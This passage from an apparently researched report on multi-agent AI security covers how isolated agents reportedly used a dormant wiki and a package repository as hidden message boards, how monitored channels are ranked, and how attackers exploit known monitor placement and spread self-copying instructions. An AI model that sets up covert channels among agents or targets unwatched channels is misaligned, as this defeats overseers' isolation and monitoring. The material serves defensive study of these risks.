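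The durations differ because they start from different events. The last burst came 52 days after the first test edits and 39 days after the first posts on DseWiki. The totals probably differ because they count different things. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports about 18,000 posts left by agents and nearly 17,000 specific edits identified as theirs. "More than 15,000" is consistent with either figure. Whichever total is used, the week from June 16 accounts for around three-quarters or more of the activity.

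The number of agents is less certain. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different names, but the agents chose their own names, so one agent may have used several and different agents may have picked the same one. Public edits also don't show how many agents read the wiki without editing it.

It is unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure website, but Willison suggests that training may have been responsible. If agents did better on their tasks when they used the wiki, training could have reinforced the habit, and later versions of the model would have started with its location already learned. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Willison wrote. If it is right, the model itself was a second shared store, which carried the wiki's location from one generation of agents to the next.

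Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that agents had reached 12 websites besides DseWiki, with activity both before and after the period in the original report. The researchers believed these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding new sites. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July attack had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

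The extra sites weaken the case for guarding any particular store. Agents trying to communicate can try one website after another, and the web has far more editable pages than a defender could list. The repository, by contrast, was one of the few things that all the isolated agents could reach.

### A map with agents and stores

A map of intended channels would have shown the ExploitGym agents as 1,200 points with no arrows between them. Every agent would have had a betweenness of zero, so the map would have shown no bridges. Adding the repository as a supplier of packages wouldn't have helped, because all its arrows would run to the agents. A path from one agent to another appears only when the map also includes arrows from agents to the repository. A map used to find bridges therefore has to include what agents are able to write to a store, whatever the store is for.

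This calls for a graph whose nodes are agents and stores and whose arrows show writing and reading, like the one in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. One agent can reach another through a store if the first can write to it and the second can read it.

Suppose *w* agents can write to a store, *r* agents can read it, and *b* agents can do both. Each writer can reach every reader except itself, so the store creates

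*w* × *r* − *b*

channels. If all *n* agents can both read and write, this becomes *n*² − *n*, or *n*(*n* − 1). For 1,200 agents that is 1,438,800 channels, all from a single store. The two-type graph needs only 2,400 arrows to represent them. If only ten of the agents could write and all could read, the number of channels would fall to 11,990.

Leaving the store off the map and drawing all the channels directly between agents, as Price and colleagues did with Moltbook's forums, hides the bridge. If we replace X in the nine-agent network with a store that all four A agents and all four B agents can read and write, the store's betweenness is 16, the same as X's was. If we then leave the store off the map, each of the eight agents has a direct channel to the other seven, so every agent's betweenness is zero. The two groups appear as one, and the map doesn't show that removing the store, a single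 file, would separate them again.

The formula gives the largest possible number of channels, because it ignores the order in which agents read and write. If no two of the 1,200 agents had run at the same time, each could have reached only those that came later, and there would be half as many channels, or 719,400. The real number for the board is between the two, since many agents overlapped but some had stopped before others arrived.

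Far fewer channels carried anything that mattered. Wijk and colleagues counted about 25,000 messages addressed to a particular agent, and think the true number was higher. Even if each of these had connected a different pair of agents, they would have used less than 2% of the possible channels. Every agent could read the other messages, but none could follow them all. The agent whose mailbox nobody used had created it because the list of messages had become too long to read comfortably. Records of what each agent opened would show which possible channels were actually used.

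Nobody can map every store on the open web, but it may be enough to map how agents reach the web. Willison infers that the agents on DseWiki sent all their web traffic through one OpenAI server. If so, every path from an agent to any wiki, and so to any other agent, would run through that server. A defender could have marked the server as a bridge without knowing about DseWiki.

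## Which channels should a defender watch first?

An operator who had marked OpenAI's web server as a bridge would still have had to decide what to check there. Recording traffic takes fairly little computing. TechInformed reports that government guidance from May 2026 calls for monitoring all agent operations, including tool calls and memory. Having a second model judge each message before delivery takes much more computing. *MESA* describes one test in which a detector that read every message in workflows of five or six agents wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones and needed more than four times as many calls as a detector that watched a fifth of the channels.

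The defender has a budget *b*, such as 20%, which is the fraction of the set of channels *E* that can be protected. The defender scores every channel using only information available before any attack, then protects the highest-scoring *b* × |*E*| channels, rounded up.

### How *MESA* scores a channel

*MESA* combines eight features of a channel from agent *u* to agent *v* in a workflow with *n* agents. The first six come from the map, and the last two from running the workflow on ordinary tasks.

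| Feature | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | Share of shortest paths that use the channel, summed over all pairs of agents | Raises it |
| Information bottleneck | 1 if there is no other route from *u* to *v*, otherwise 1 − 1/*L*, where *L* is the length of the shortest detour | Raises it |
| Bridge indicator | 1 if there is no other route from *u* to *v*, otherwise 0 | Raises it |
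| Endpoint centrality | The larger of the two agents' degrees, divided by *n* − 1 | Lowers it |
| Sender's out-degree | Number of channels out of *u*, divided by *n* − 1 | Lowers it |
| Receiver's in-degree | Number of channels into *v*, divided by *n* − 1 | Lowers it |
| Removal test | Accuracy lost when the channel is missing | Raises it |
| Blanking test | Accuracy lost when filler without information replaces the channel's messages | Raises it |

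The bottleneck feature rests on the same idea as Granovetter's local bridges, that a channel matters more if the detour around it is long. The bridge indicator is looser than the graph-theory test. It depends only on whether *u* has another route to *v*, so a channel can count as a bridge even if removing it leaves all the agents connected.

The researchers also tried three other features and dropped them. One was supposed to measure whether the receiver could get the same information elsewhere, but it mostly reflected how many other sources the receiver had. The other two measured how much the receiver's reply changes without the message and how close the receiver is to the final decision. Neither improved the ranking enough to be worth measuring.

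The features are on very different scales, so the method converts each one except the bridge indicator to a rank between 0 and 1. Tied channels share the average of their ranks. If a feature lowers the risk, the method uses 1 minus the rank. The final score is the unweighted average of all eight numbers. The researchers also fitted weights to attack data, but that version did slightly worse on topologies left out of the fitting.

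### Scoring a small workflow by hand

Suppose a refund workflow has four agents. The front-desk agent reads the customer's message and writes to the records agent and the supervisor. The records agent looks up the order and reports to the supervisor, which decides on the refund and instructs the payments agent. The accuracy losses in the removal and blanking tests below are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the number used in the average.

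| Feature | Front desk → records | Front desk → supervisor | Records → supervisor | Supervisor → payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0.50 | 2 → 0.50 | 3 → 1 |
| Information bottleneck | 1 → 0.67 | 0.5 → 0 | 1 → 0.67 | 1 → 0.67 |
| Bridge indicator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Endpoint centrality | 0.67 → 1 | 1 → 0.33 | 1 → 0.33 | 1 → 0.33 |
| Sender's out-degree | 0.67 → 0.17 | 0.67 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.83 |
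| Receiver's in-degree | 0.33 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.17 | 0.67 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.83 |
| **Average of the six map features** | **0.61** | **0.19** | **0.58** | **0.78** |
| Removal test (points lost) | 0 → 0 | 10 → 0.33 | 40 → 0.67 | 50 → 1 |
| Blanking test (points lost) | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0.33 | 35 → 0.67 | 50 → 1 |
| **Average of all eight** | **0.46** | **0.23** | **0.60** | **0.83** |

For example, three channels tie for the highest bottleneck value. They share ranks 2, 3 and 4, so each gets the average rank of 3, which is 0.67 on a scale where rank 1 is 0 and rank 4 is 1.

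The supervisor's instruction to the payments agent ranks first whether channels are scored by the map alone or by the full score. If a defender can watch only two channels, the second choice depends on the score used. On the map alone, it is the channel from the front desk to the records agent, because there is no other route between them and neither is especially well connected. On the full score, it is the records agent's report, because in this example the supervisor can't decide well without the order, whereas the records agent can find the order without the front desk's message.

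The nine-agent network has no tasks to run, but the six map features can still rank its 28 one-way channels. The four channels into and out of X each score 0.71, and no other channel scores above 0.44. So the map half of the score finds a bridge when there is a clear one.

### How well does the ranking predict damage?

To measure damage, the researchers corrupted one channel at a time, replacing its messages with relevant but wrong information. An attack counted as successful if the workflow then failed a task it otherwise got right. The main tests used a customer-service workflow with 20 cases about returns and warranties. Each of the workflow's five roles could see only some of the records.

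Attacks on the most damaging 20% of channels accounted for 59% of all successes. This probably overstates the concentration a little, because the researchers picked those channels after seeing the results and some may have reached the top by luck. *MESA* ranked the channels without using any attack results. The table shows the share of successful attacks that began on the selected channels.

| Budget | Random choice | Map features only | All eight features |
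|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of channels | 15.5% | 16.9% | 33.9% |
| 20% of channels | 22.0% | 24.9% | 42.9% |

Even a ranking based on the attack results would have covered only 39.6% of attacks at the smaller budget. The workflows had between 4 and 14 channels, so a 10% budget, rounded up, meant watching one or two. This rounding is probably why random choice covered more than 10% of attacks.

The map features did barely better than chance at finding the dangerous channels, but these networks were a poor test of bridges. In a one-way ring, every channel has the same map features. In a star with two-way channels, a message to the hub has a well-connected receiver and a message from the hub has a well-connected sender, so the two degree features cancel out and all the channels tie again. None of the workflows was large enough to contain separate communities joined by a few crossings.

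The full score's usefulness also depends on information being unevenly distributed. In a software-engineering workflow where all agents received the same specification, the score beat random choice by only 1.2 percentage points at either budget. In dense random networks of seven agents, it was only weakly related to the damage. A channel seems to matter most when it carries information the receiver can't get elsewhere. This resembles Burt's idea of redundant contacts, except that here the redundancy is in what the contacts know.

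The ranking did carry over to LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agent workflows. Scores from the original software had a rank correlation with the damage measured in LangGraph of 0.71 for one language model and 0.86 for the other. The roles, tasks and topologies were the same, so this shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the software, but not that it would work for a different company's workflow.

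### Adding a detector

Covering an attack's starting point doesn't stop the attack, so the researchers next placed a detector on the selected channels to compare each message's claims with the receiver's other evidence. Clean accuracy is accuracy on tasks without an attack.

| Where the detector was | Attacks prevented | Clean accuracy | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of channels | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
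| Top 20% by *MESA* | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Top 40% by *MESA* | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All channels | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Watching the right fifth of the channels prevented almost as many attacks as watching all of them. But even watching all of them prevented only about a third of attacks, so once that fifth is covered, a better detector would help more than better placement. These estimates are rough because they come from ten combinations of model and topology, with 95% confidence intervals of 21–44% for the ranked channels and 0–29% for the random ones.

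Ranked placement lowered clean accuracy by four points compared with random placement, even though the detector wrongly flagged harmless messages at about the same rate. This is probably because the blanking test gives high scores to channels whose messages the workflow can't do without, and the detector blanked every message it flagged. False alarms therefore do the most harm on the channels most worth guarding. Itkin's simulation suggested this problem for bridges, and here it appears in workflows of language models.

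### When the attacker knows the ranking

An attacker can use the same ranking to choose targets. Attacks on two channels at once succeeded 48% of the time when guided by *MESA*, compared with 35% when the channels were random. The researchers then let a defender protect two channels while an attacker corrupted three. One attacker knew the ranking and attacked the top three channels. The other also knew the defender's method for choosing channels, but not the result of any random draw.

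| Channels the defender protects | Success when the attacker knows the ranking | Success when the attacker also knows the defender's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two drawn from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Two drawn from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |

Always protecting the same channels works well until the attacker learns which ones they are and moves to the best unprotected ones. Choosing at random from the top four channels before each run gives slightly less protection against an attacker who doesn't know the fixed choice, but the gain against one who does is larger. Even so, nearly half the attacks succeed. The figures come from three sparse topologies and two small models, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

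Attacks on channels between internal agents did the most damage, and about 70% of them succeeded in the ring. But to reach those channels directly, an attacker must control an internal agent or be able to intercept its messages. Attacks through the customer-facing agent or the database agent succeeded 5–18% of the time. The database agent was the more dangerous of the two because other agents treated its reports as facts but trusted the customer's words less.

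When the researchers limited attackers to reachable channels and protected the top-ranked one, the attack success rate fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in the star layout but didn't fall measurably in the ring, mesh and hybrid layouts. A company that already keeps outsiders away from its most important channels may therefore gain little from the ranking until something gets past that barrier.

### Why do well-connected agents lower one score and raise another?

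Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, rank whole agents instead of channels. Their importance score is

importance(*i*) = degree(*i*) + betweenness(*i*) + closeness(*i*),

with each term rescaled so that large networks don't automatically get larger values. Closeness is high for an agent with short paths to all the others. The defense audits the 30% of agents with the highest scores, and traces an error back through earlier messages if it finds one.

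In the nine-agent network, with each term scaled to a maximum of 1, A1 and B1 each score 1.57, X scores 1.39 and A2 scores 0.78. The defense would audit the top 30 percent of agents, which is 2.7 of the nine, so it would audit X only if that number is rounded up.

Wang and colleagues tested the selection on commonsense questions with six working agents, one of them malicious. In a star network, accuracy under attack was 68.7% with no auditing, 85.7% when the defense audited random agents, 90.8% when it audited the most important ones and 91.1% when it audited everyone. In a ring or a complete network, where all positions are equivalent, targeting made almost no difference. Most of the benefit came from auditing any agents, and choosing them by position added about five points in the star, where positions were most unequal.

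A well-connected agent raises this score but lowers the score *MESA* gives to channels that touch it. The two methods assume different attacks. *MESA* corrupted a single channel. If a supervisor hears from four agents and one report is false, the other three may contradict it. If a sender has many outgoing channels, its true message probably reaches other agents that can correct the false version.

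None of this helps if the well-connected agent is itself harmful, which is why Abedini and colleagues found attackers much more successful at a star's hub than at its edge. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, report an even larger gap in a LangGraph workflow, where an error injected at the hub always caused failure, compared with 9.7% of the time for an error injected at an outer agent.

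A defender should therefore choose the score according to what might go wrong. The channel ranking suits a wrong database entry or a tampered report, which affects one channel at first. The whole-agent score is safer for agents that read outside material, because a self-copying instruction can take over the agent that reads it and then spread through all of that agent's channels. *MESA*'s attacks changed facts in messages but never told an agent to pass anything on, so its results don't show which channels a self-copying instruction would use.

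### Checks that duplicate each other

Both rankings score each position separately, so a defender who can watch only a few channels may choose redundant ones. In the nine-agent network, the four channels around X have equal map scores. A defender who can watch two might pick A1→X and X→B1, but this would check everything going from the A group to the B group twice and leave traffic in the other direction unchecked. Watching A1→X and B1→X instead would cover both directions.

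Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, avoid this by scoring sets of checkpoints. They give each agent's output a weight:

weight = rounds since that agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on this one).

For every output in the workflow, the program adds up the weights of the unchecked outputs that feed into it, including its own. The sum of these totals is the workflow's unchecked exposure. The program picks the checkpoint that would reduce this exposure most, then recalculates and picks again until the budget runs out. A second checkpoint on a route that already has one removes less exposure, so the program usually picks it later.

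With 20% of agents malicious and a budget of 40% of the possible checkpoints, this method scored 86.0% on logic puzzles, compared with 82.0% for random checkpoints. On research tasks, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.82. Both parts of the weight helped, but the time since the last audit mattered more. Removing it lowered the score on a set of coordination tasks from 0.82 to 0.76, while removing the number of dependent outputs lowered it only to 0.79. A defender who always watches the same central agents may therefore do worse than one who eventually checks every agent.

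The same experiments give a good reason to keep the budget small. On tasks with no attack, Wang and colleagues found no false alarms when they audited 20% of the candidates. The false-alarm rate was about 5–6% when they audited 40% and 12–16% when they audited all of them.

A defender may also want to find out where a problem started. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses observation points that together make it possible to tell different sources of error apart. The paper studies ordinary faults, but the reasoning applies to attacks too. If an error is already visible after the retrieval stage, it can't have started in the reasoning stage that follows, so a defender learns more by observing both stages than by observing one of them closely.

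### A map that both sides want

All these methods need a map of the channels between agents. *MESA* ranks only the channels in the declared workflow, and those channels have to last long enough to test. It would have missed the message board in OpenAI's package repository. The ranking also needs updating whenever someone changes a model, a role or a connection.

Many organizations don't even have a complete list of their agents. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see which agents they had. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

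A good map is also useful to attackers. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* that it would show them which agents have many incoming channels or high betweenness. Keeping the map private may not be enough, because agents that talk to each other tend to produce related text, and an outsider who sees enough of it can work out which agents are connected.

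In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored attacks on how well they recovered the channels, where 1 means the attacker found every channel and invented none. The strongest attack they tried scored above 0.87. After they added decoy channels, it scored 0.62, and the agents' final answers stayed largely the same. Another defense, by He and colleagues, leaves the real channels alone and alters the evidence that outsiders see. Both approaches make the map harder to recover, but an attacker who scores 0.62 still gets much of it right.

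It is therefore safer to assume the attacker has the map, as *MESA* does. Its results suggest that the list of watched channels needs at least as much protection as the map, since attackers did far better once they knew which channels were watched.

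## What can be done at a bridge to stop the spread?

After choosing which channels to watch, a defender can reduce contact, for example by removing a channel, isolating an agent or stopping agents from writing to a shared store. The defender can also reduce transmission by filtering, rewriting or delaying messages. Other interventions lower susceptibility, so that an agent is less likely to adopt harmful behavior from the messages it reads, or speed up recovery by cleaning an agent's memory or restarting the agent from a trusted state.

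The infection equation from *Agent Smith* gives a rough estimate of how much these measures would help. Lower transmission or susceptibility reduces *T*, the chance that a carrier passes the image on, and faster recovery raises *R*, the chance that a carrier loses it. With *T* at 0.8 and *R* at 0.1, the share of agents carrying the image settled at 75%. Halving *T* would lower that to 50%, while raising *R* to 0.4 would end the spread. The equation pairs agents at random, so it can't show what happens when a defender reduces contact in one place.

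### Closing or splitting a shared store

If the four A agents and four B agents share a file that all eight can read and write, the file creates 8 × 7 = 56 channels. If the agents can only read it, it creates none, but a person or a trusted program then has to keep it up to date. Giving each team its own file leaves 24 channels, all inside the teams. If the B agents need the A agents' results, a third file that only the A agents can write and only the B agents can read adds 16 channels, all from A agents to B agents.

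Hiding each agent's activity from the others might have helped in OpenAI's package repository. The agents needed the repository only to fetch software, so this change would probably have stopped them from using it as a message board while still letting them get packages. OpenAI's switch to a fresh copy worked only as a recovery measure, because agents could still write to the new copy.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on separating the parts of agent systems. It suggests that dividing up memory and limiting each agent's privileges may stay effective longer than filtering prompts alone. The survey doesn't measure this, but a test in *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication. The test compared the paper's own defense with several others, including AgentSafe, which sorts information into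 tiers and limits what each agent can see.

Among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, AgentSafe cut the share that followed a malicious tool instruction from 67.5% to 12.0%. It hardly reduced the share that gave wrong answers to commonsense questions when other agents argued for those answers (59.3% without it, 55.6% with it). Access rules can keep an agent away from data it has no reason to see, but a false argument can arrive through a channel the agent needs for its work. AgentSafe enforces its tiers through prompts, so the test doesn't show how well a store would work if the software itself could block an agent from writing to it.

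### What happens when there is a second route?

Suppose a copied instruction has taken over all four A agents in the nine-agent network. A1 sends X ten messages, and X, if converted, sends ten to B1. Each message has a 20% chance of converting its reader. The instruction therefore has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of crossing each hop, and about an 80% chance of crossing both and reaching the B group.

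Now suppose A2 also has a direct channel to B2 that the defender hasn't noticed. The table shows the chance that at least one B agent converts, depending on how many messages A2 sends.

| Intervention | No second route | A2 sends one message | A2 sends ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% | 98% |
| Halve transmission from X to B1 | 58% | 67% | 96% |
| Cut the link between X and B1 | 0% | 20% | 89% |
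| Make X immune | 0% | 20% | 89% |
| Halve every agent's susceptibility | 42% | 48% | 80% |

Cutting the link and immunizing X both work perfectly if the map of the network is right. If there is also a busy hidden channel, they barely help, and halving everyone's susceptibility does better because it also protects B2. Cutting the link can even raise the chance of crossing, from 84% to 89%, if the agents move their conversation to the hidden channel and A2 sends ten messages there instead of one.

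The first column may also understate the benefit of halving transmission. It is calculated as if each harmful message had an independent chance of getting past the filter, so an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed. A filter that always blocked half of all attacks and never blocked the rest would let the instruction across 40% of the time instead of 58%.

Cutting the link and immunizing X have the same effect on the B group. But cutting the link also stops the two teams from exchanging useful work, and it leaves X with an 89% chance of converting, which matters if X has valuable permissions. An immune X can carry on working. However, the immunization may be incomplete. If each message still had a 2% chance of converting X, the instruction would reach the B group through X 16% of the time.

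### Cutting off suspicious agents

A fixed cut at X blocks useful messages even when there is no attack. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts channels only after an agent starts to look compromised. It uses a graph neural network, a model that makes a prediction about each node from that node's data and its neighbors' data. After every round of conversation, the defense converts the agents' replies and messages into lists of numbers, and the model uses them to estimate the probability that each agent is under attack. Agents that look too risky lose their outgoing channels in the next round but can still receive messages.

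This can happen anywhere in the network, so the defender doesn't have to choose a bridge in advance. But the defense needs the map, the text of every message and a set of past attacks with the compromised agents labeled.

How well G-Safeguard works depends heavily on the agents' model. In a chain of agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the share that followed a malicious tool instruction rose from 3.1% in the first round to 36.5% three rounds later. With G-Safeguard, it ended at 3.0%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share started at 50.0% and rose to 69.6% without the defense and 60.8% with it. Most of that 60.8% was present from the first round, so cutting channels couldn't remove it, but the defense also prevented less than half of the increase.

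G-Safeguard also struggles with kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. *BlindGuard* needs no labeled attacks because it learns only from normal conversations. During training, it adds random noise to the numerical versions of some agents' replies and learns to tell the altered ones from the rest. In use, it scores each agent by how much it differs from the others, then disconnects the three with the highest scores.

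G-Safeguard usually did better than BlindGuard on familiar attacks. In a star network, 50.3% of agents gave wrong answers without a defense, compared with 22.0% with BlindGuard and 19.3% with G-Safeguard. When the researchers trained G-Safeguard on planted instructions and tested it on poisoned memories, BlindGuard did better in three of four topologies. In the chain, 19.0% of agents failed with G-Safeguard and 9.0% with BlindGuard.

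There were always exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard always disconnected three, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have. When it used a fixed cutoff score instead, the figure for the star rose from 22.0% to 27.0%.

In a star, a compromised outer agent that the detector misses can harm everyone by misleading the center, which then passes the error to all the others. Disconnecting the center blocks this route even if the center is innocent, as happened in the case described earlier. But stars were not unusually fragile in the paper's measurements. In another test, BlindGuard could disconnect only two agents, so at least one attacker always remained. The share of agents giving wrong answers to general-knowledge questions rose by about 7 percentage points in the star, the chain and the random network, and by 2 in the tree.

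Neither defense did much damage to ordinary work. On commonsense questions without an attack, accuracy was 90.0% with no defense and between 88.3% and 91.7% with either one. BlindGuard presumably disconnected three innocent agents every time, but the group could probably spare them because all the agents were answering the same question. A team in which only one agent can look up the order would suffer much more from losing that agent.

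These networks were chains, trees, stars or random graphs, and none was built to have separate communities. That gap is especially serious for BlindGuard, which compares each agent with the average of the whole network. If a company has 40 agents writing software and four drafting contracts, the contract agents will probably look the strangest. The method could also fail once an attack has converted most of the agents, since the healthy ones would then be unusual.

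### Agents that have already converted

Disconnecting the original attacker doesn't help with the agents it has already converted. Zhou and colleagues compared a defense against attackers alone with one that also covered converted agents. After three rounds, attack success under the attacker-only defense was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tool instructions.

Their own defense, INFA-GUARD, therefore estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it started out harmless but has been converted. It looks for changes in an agent's replies from round to round, because a converted agent's replies should shift while an attacker's are harmful from the beginning. It keeps all the channels open, but replaces attackers with copies of the agent it rates least suspicious and has a language model rewrite converted agents' replies.

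Zhou and colleagues report these results for GPT-4o-mini agents in random networks. Each figure is the share of agents that gave a wrong answer or followed the attacker after three rounds.

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to commonsense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Malicious tool instructions | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

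In the tests with poisoned memories, INFA-GUARD also raised the accuracy of the group's majority answer from 63.3% without a defense to 96.7%. But all of these tests involved an attack, so they don't show how often the defense would rewrite a harmless reply or replace an innocent agent. Replacing X could disrupt the group's work, because the replacement has the role, memory and tools of the agent it was copied from. For example, a copy of A2 would have X's channels but would lack X's knowledge.

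INFA-GUARD needs labeled attacks for training and at least one round of conversation before it can act. It could also fail at an unnoticed bridge, because it relies on the map and assumes that an agent can convert only if one of its neighbors is an attacker or has converted. Suppose attacker A2 converts B2 through the hidden channel. On the map, B2 is four hops from A2 and surrounded by healthy agents. If B2's estimated probability of having converted isn't rising, the defense dismisses the warning as a false alarm. If it is rising, the defense attributes the conversion to B2's most suspicious neighbor, which is innocent.

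If an agent looks convincingly infected but has no infected neighbor, a defender could also take that as a good reason to look for a channel missing from the map. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, and their chain, tree, star and random networks weren't designed to have separate communities.

### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and INFA-GUARD all act only after an agent has produced something suspicious. By then the agent may have deleted a file or sent out a password. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before its recipient reads it.

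The defense adds the message to a numerical model of the recipient and estimates how the effect would spread to other agents. A second model, trained only on normal conversations, then tries to reconstruct the result. It reconstructs familiar situations well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that the message is harmful. The cutoff is

median error + 3 × 1.4826 × the median distance from that median,

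with both medians taken from normal conversations. The factor 1.4826 makes the rule equivalent to three standard deviations if the errors follow a bell curve.

SAIGuard blocks harmful messages that come from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again. This suits a bridge well because the teams on both sides may depend on the sender.

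Shi and colleagues compared their defense with the earlier ones in networks of eight agents and averaged the results over chains, trees, stars and random graphs. "All attacks" is the average over planted instructions, malicious tools, poisoned memories and tampered messages.

| Defense | Task accuracy under attack | Attack success, all attacks | Attack success, planted instructions | Attack success, poisoned memories |
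|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 34.6% | 19.3% | 51.2% |
| G-Safeguard | 79.5% | 17.4% | 9.4% | 39.7% |
| BlindGuard | 76.1% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 39.8% |
| SAIGuard | 89.8% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

SAIGuard was far better against poisoned memories but only slightly better than G-Safeguard against planted instructions. Rankings from a single paper deserve caution. In this comparison, BlindGuard reduced the success of poisoned memories by less than a quarter, while in its own paper it usually reduced it by more than half. The papers use different setups and ways of scoring attacks, and each reports that its own defense outperforms the comparable alternatives.

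SAIGuard seems to raise few false alarms. In one test, about 98% of the messages it flagged were harmful, and it caught 99% of the harmful ones. Most harmful messages could be recognized without simulating how they would spread, since removing the simulation lowered the combined detection score (F1) only from 98.7% to 96.0%.

The version of the simulation that Shi and colleagues tested also covers only agents within two hops of the one receiving the message. For a message arriving at A2 in the nine-agent network, it would cover the A group and X but not the B agents. At X it would cover all nine, because X is within two hops of everyone. A go-between may therefore be the best place for this kind of check, but they didn't test it on separate communities. Their larger tests, with up to 80 agents, used chains, trees and stars. The defense also needs the map and examples of normal conversations,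 and it can't check messages on a channel it doesn't monitor.

### Cleaning an agent's memory

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) focuses on recovery. It tests a defense against the self-spreading image from *Agent Smith* on 128 randomly paired agents that each store up to ten images.

Before talking to anyone, each agent holds practice conversations with itself while playing four different characters. Normally the characters choose different images and talk about different things. An infected agent keeps choosing the harmful image and saying similar things, whichever character it is playing. If both the images and what the characters say are too alike, the agent treats itself as infected.

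The agent then has to find the harmful image. A sudden change since the last check suggests that the image has just arrived, so the agent deletes the newest one. Otherwise it splits its album in half, repeats the practice conversations with each half, and keeps dividing any part that still looks infected. Once such a part has three or fewer images, the agent deletes them all. This method removed 97.7% of the harmful images but also about a fifth of the harmless ones.

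Without a defense, every agent was infected at some point during 64 rounds. This defense reduced that share to at most 5.5%, and in many tests no agent was infected. An earlier defense called Cowpox released a "cure" image that agents would choose over the harmful one. It eventually reduced the number of infected agents in many tests, but by then at least 94% had been infected. The cure also made the agents' conversations more alike, since they all kept choosing the same image.

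The infection equation helps explain the result: the image can spread only if *T* is more than twice *R*. Since *T* can't exceed 1, any defense that cleans more than half of the carriers in each round will stop it. In the hardest detection test, Ma and colleagues identified 88% of infected agents. Combined with the removal rate, that gives an *R* of about 0.86, more than enough. But this assumes that each agent has one chat per round. If 20 agents read an infected file between two checks, the defender would have to clean much faster.

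The method acts inside each agent and needs no map of the network, labeled examples of attacks or extra training, although someone has to set its thresholds using healthy agents. It would work equally well for messages from known and hidden bridges. It raises a false alarm for about 6–7% of healthy agents and takes extra computing time, which doubles again if the agent plays eight characters instead of four. Ma and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' conversations but not how well the agents did useful work. They also paired the agents at random, so their experiment had no communities or bridges.

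Cleaning agents is harder when they share memory, as Jing and colleagues point out. Restoring A1 to yesterday's state doesn't remove what it wrote in a shared file this morning, or the copies other agents have made since. The order of the steps also matters, because if a defender cleans the B agents while the A agents are still infected and X is still passing messages, the instruction can cross again. It is safer to close the bridge first, clean both groups and any files they share, and then reopen the bridge.

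### Do resistant agents make placement unnecessary?

Papadopoulos and colleagues' results suggest a much simpler plan. If a short warning makes agents almost immune to a mind virus, and some models resist without one, a company could make all its agents resistant and ignore the network's structure. This would also protect against spread along routes nobody had noticed.

Resistance to one kind of attack does not reliably predict resistance to another. Zhou and colleagues ran the same attacks on two models with no defense. The table shows the share of agents that gave a wrong answer or followed the attacker after three rounds.

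| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool instructions | 67.5% | 14.3% |
| Poisoned memories | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Wrong answers to commonsense questions | 59.3% | 79.3% |
| Wrong answers to maths problems | 18.0% | 11.0% |

Qwen resisted malicious tools much better than GPT-4o-mini but was more vulnerable to false arguments, so a company that tested only malicious tools would conclude that Qwen was much safer and miss this weakness. Some of the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, but the changes over time show the same pattern. Between the first and third rounds in the same kind of network, the share of Qwen agents following the malicious tool instruction fell from 17.7% to 14.3%, while the share giving wrong commonsense answers rose from 50.0% to 79.3%.

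Warnings have a similar limit. The warning Papadopoulos and colleagues tested might not have stopped OpenAI's self-copying email, which looked like routine office work.

The objection still holds for protection as cheap as a warning, but placement matters for more expensive kinds, such as a costlier model, a human reviewer or repeated practice conversations. If a company could afford such protection for only one of the nine agents in the network, X would be a good choice, provided the company had tested the protection against the kinds of attack likely to reach X.
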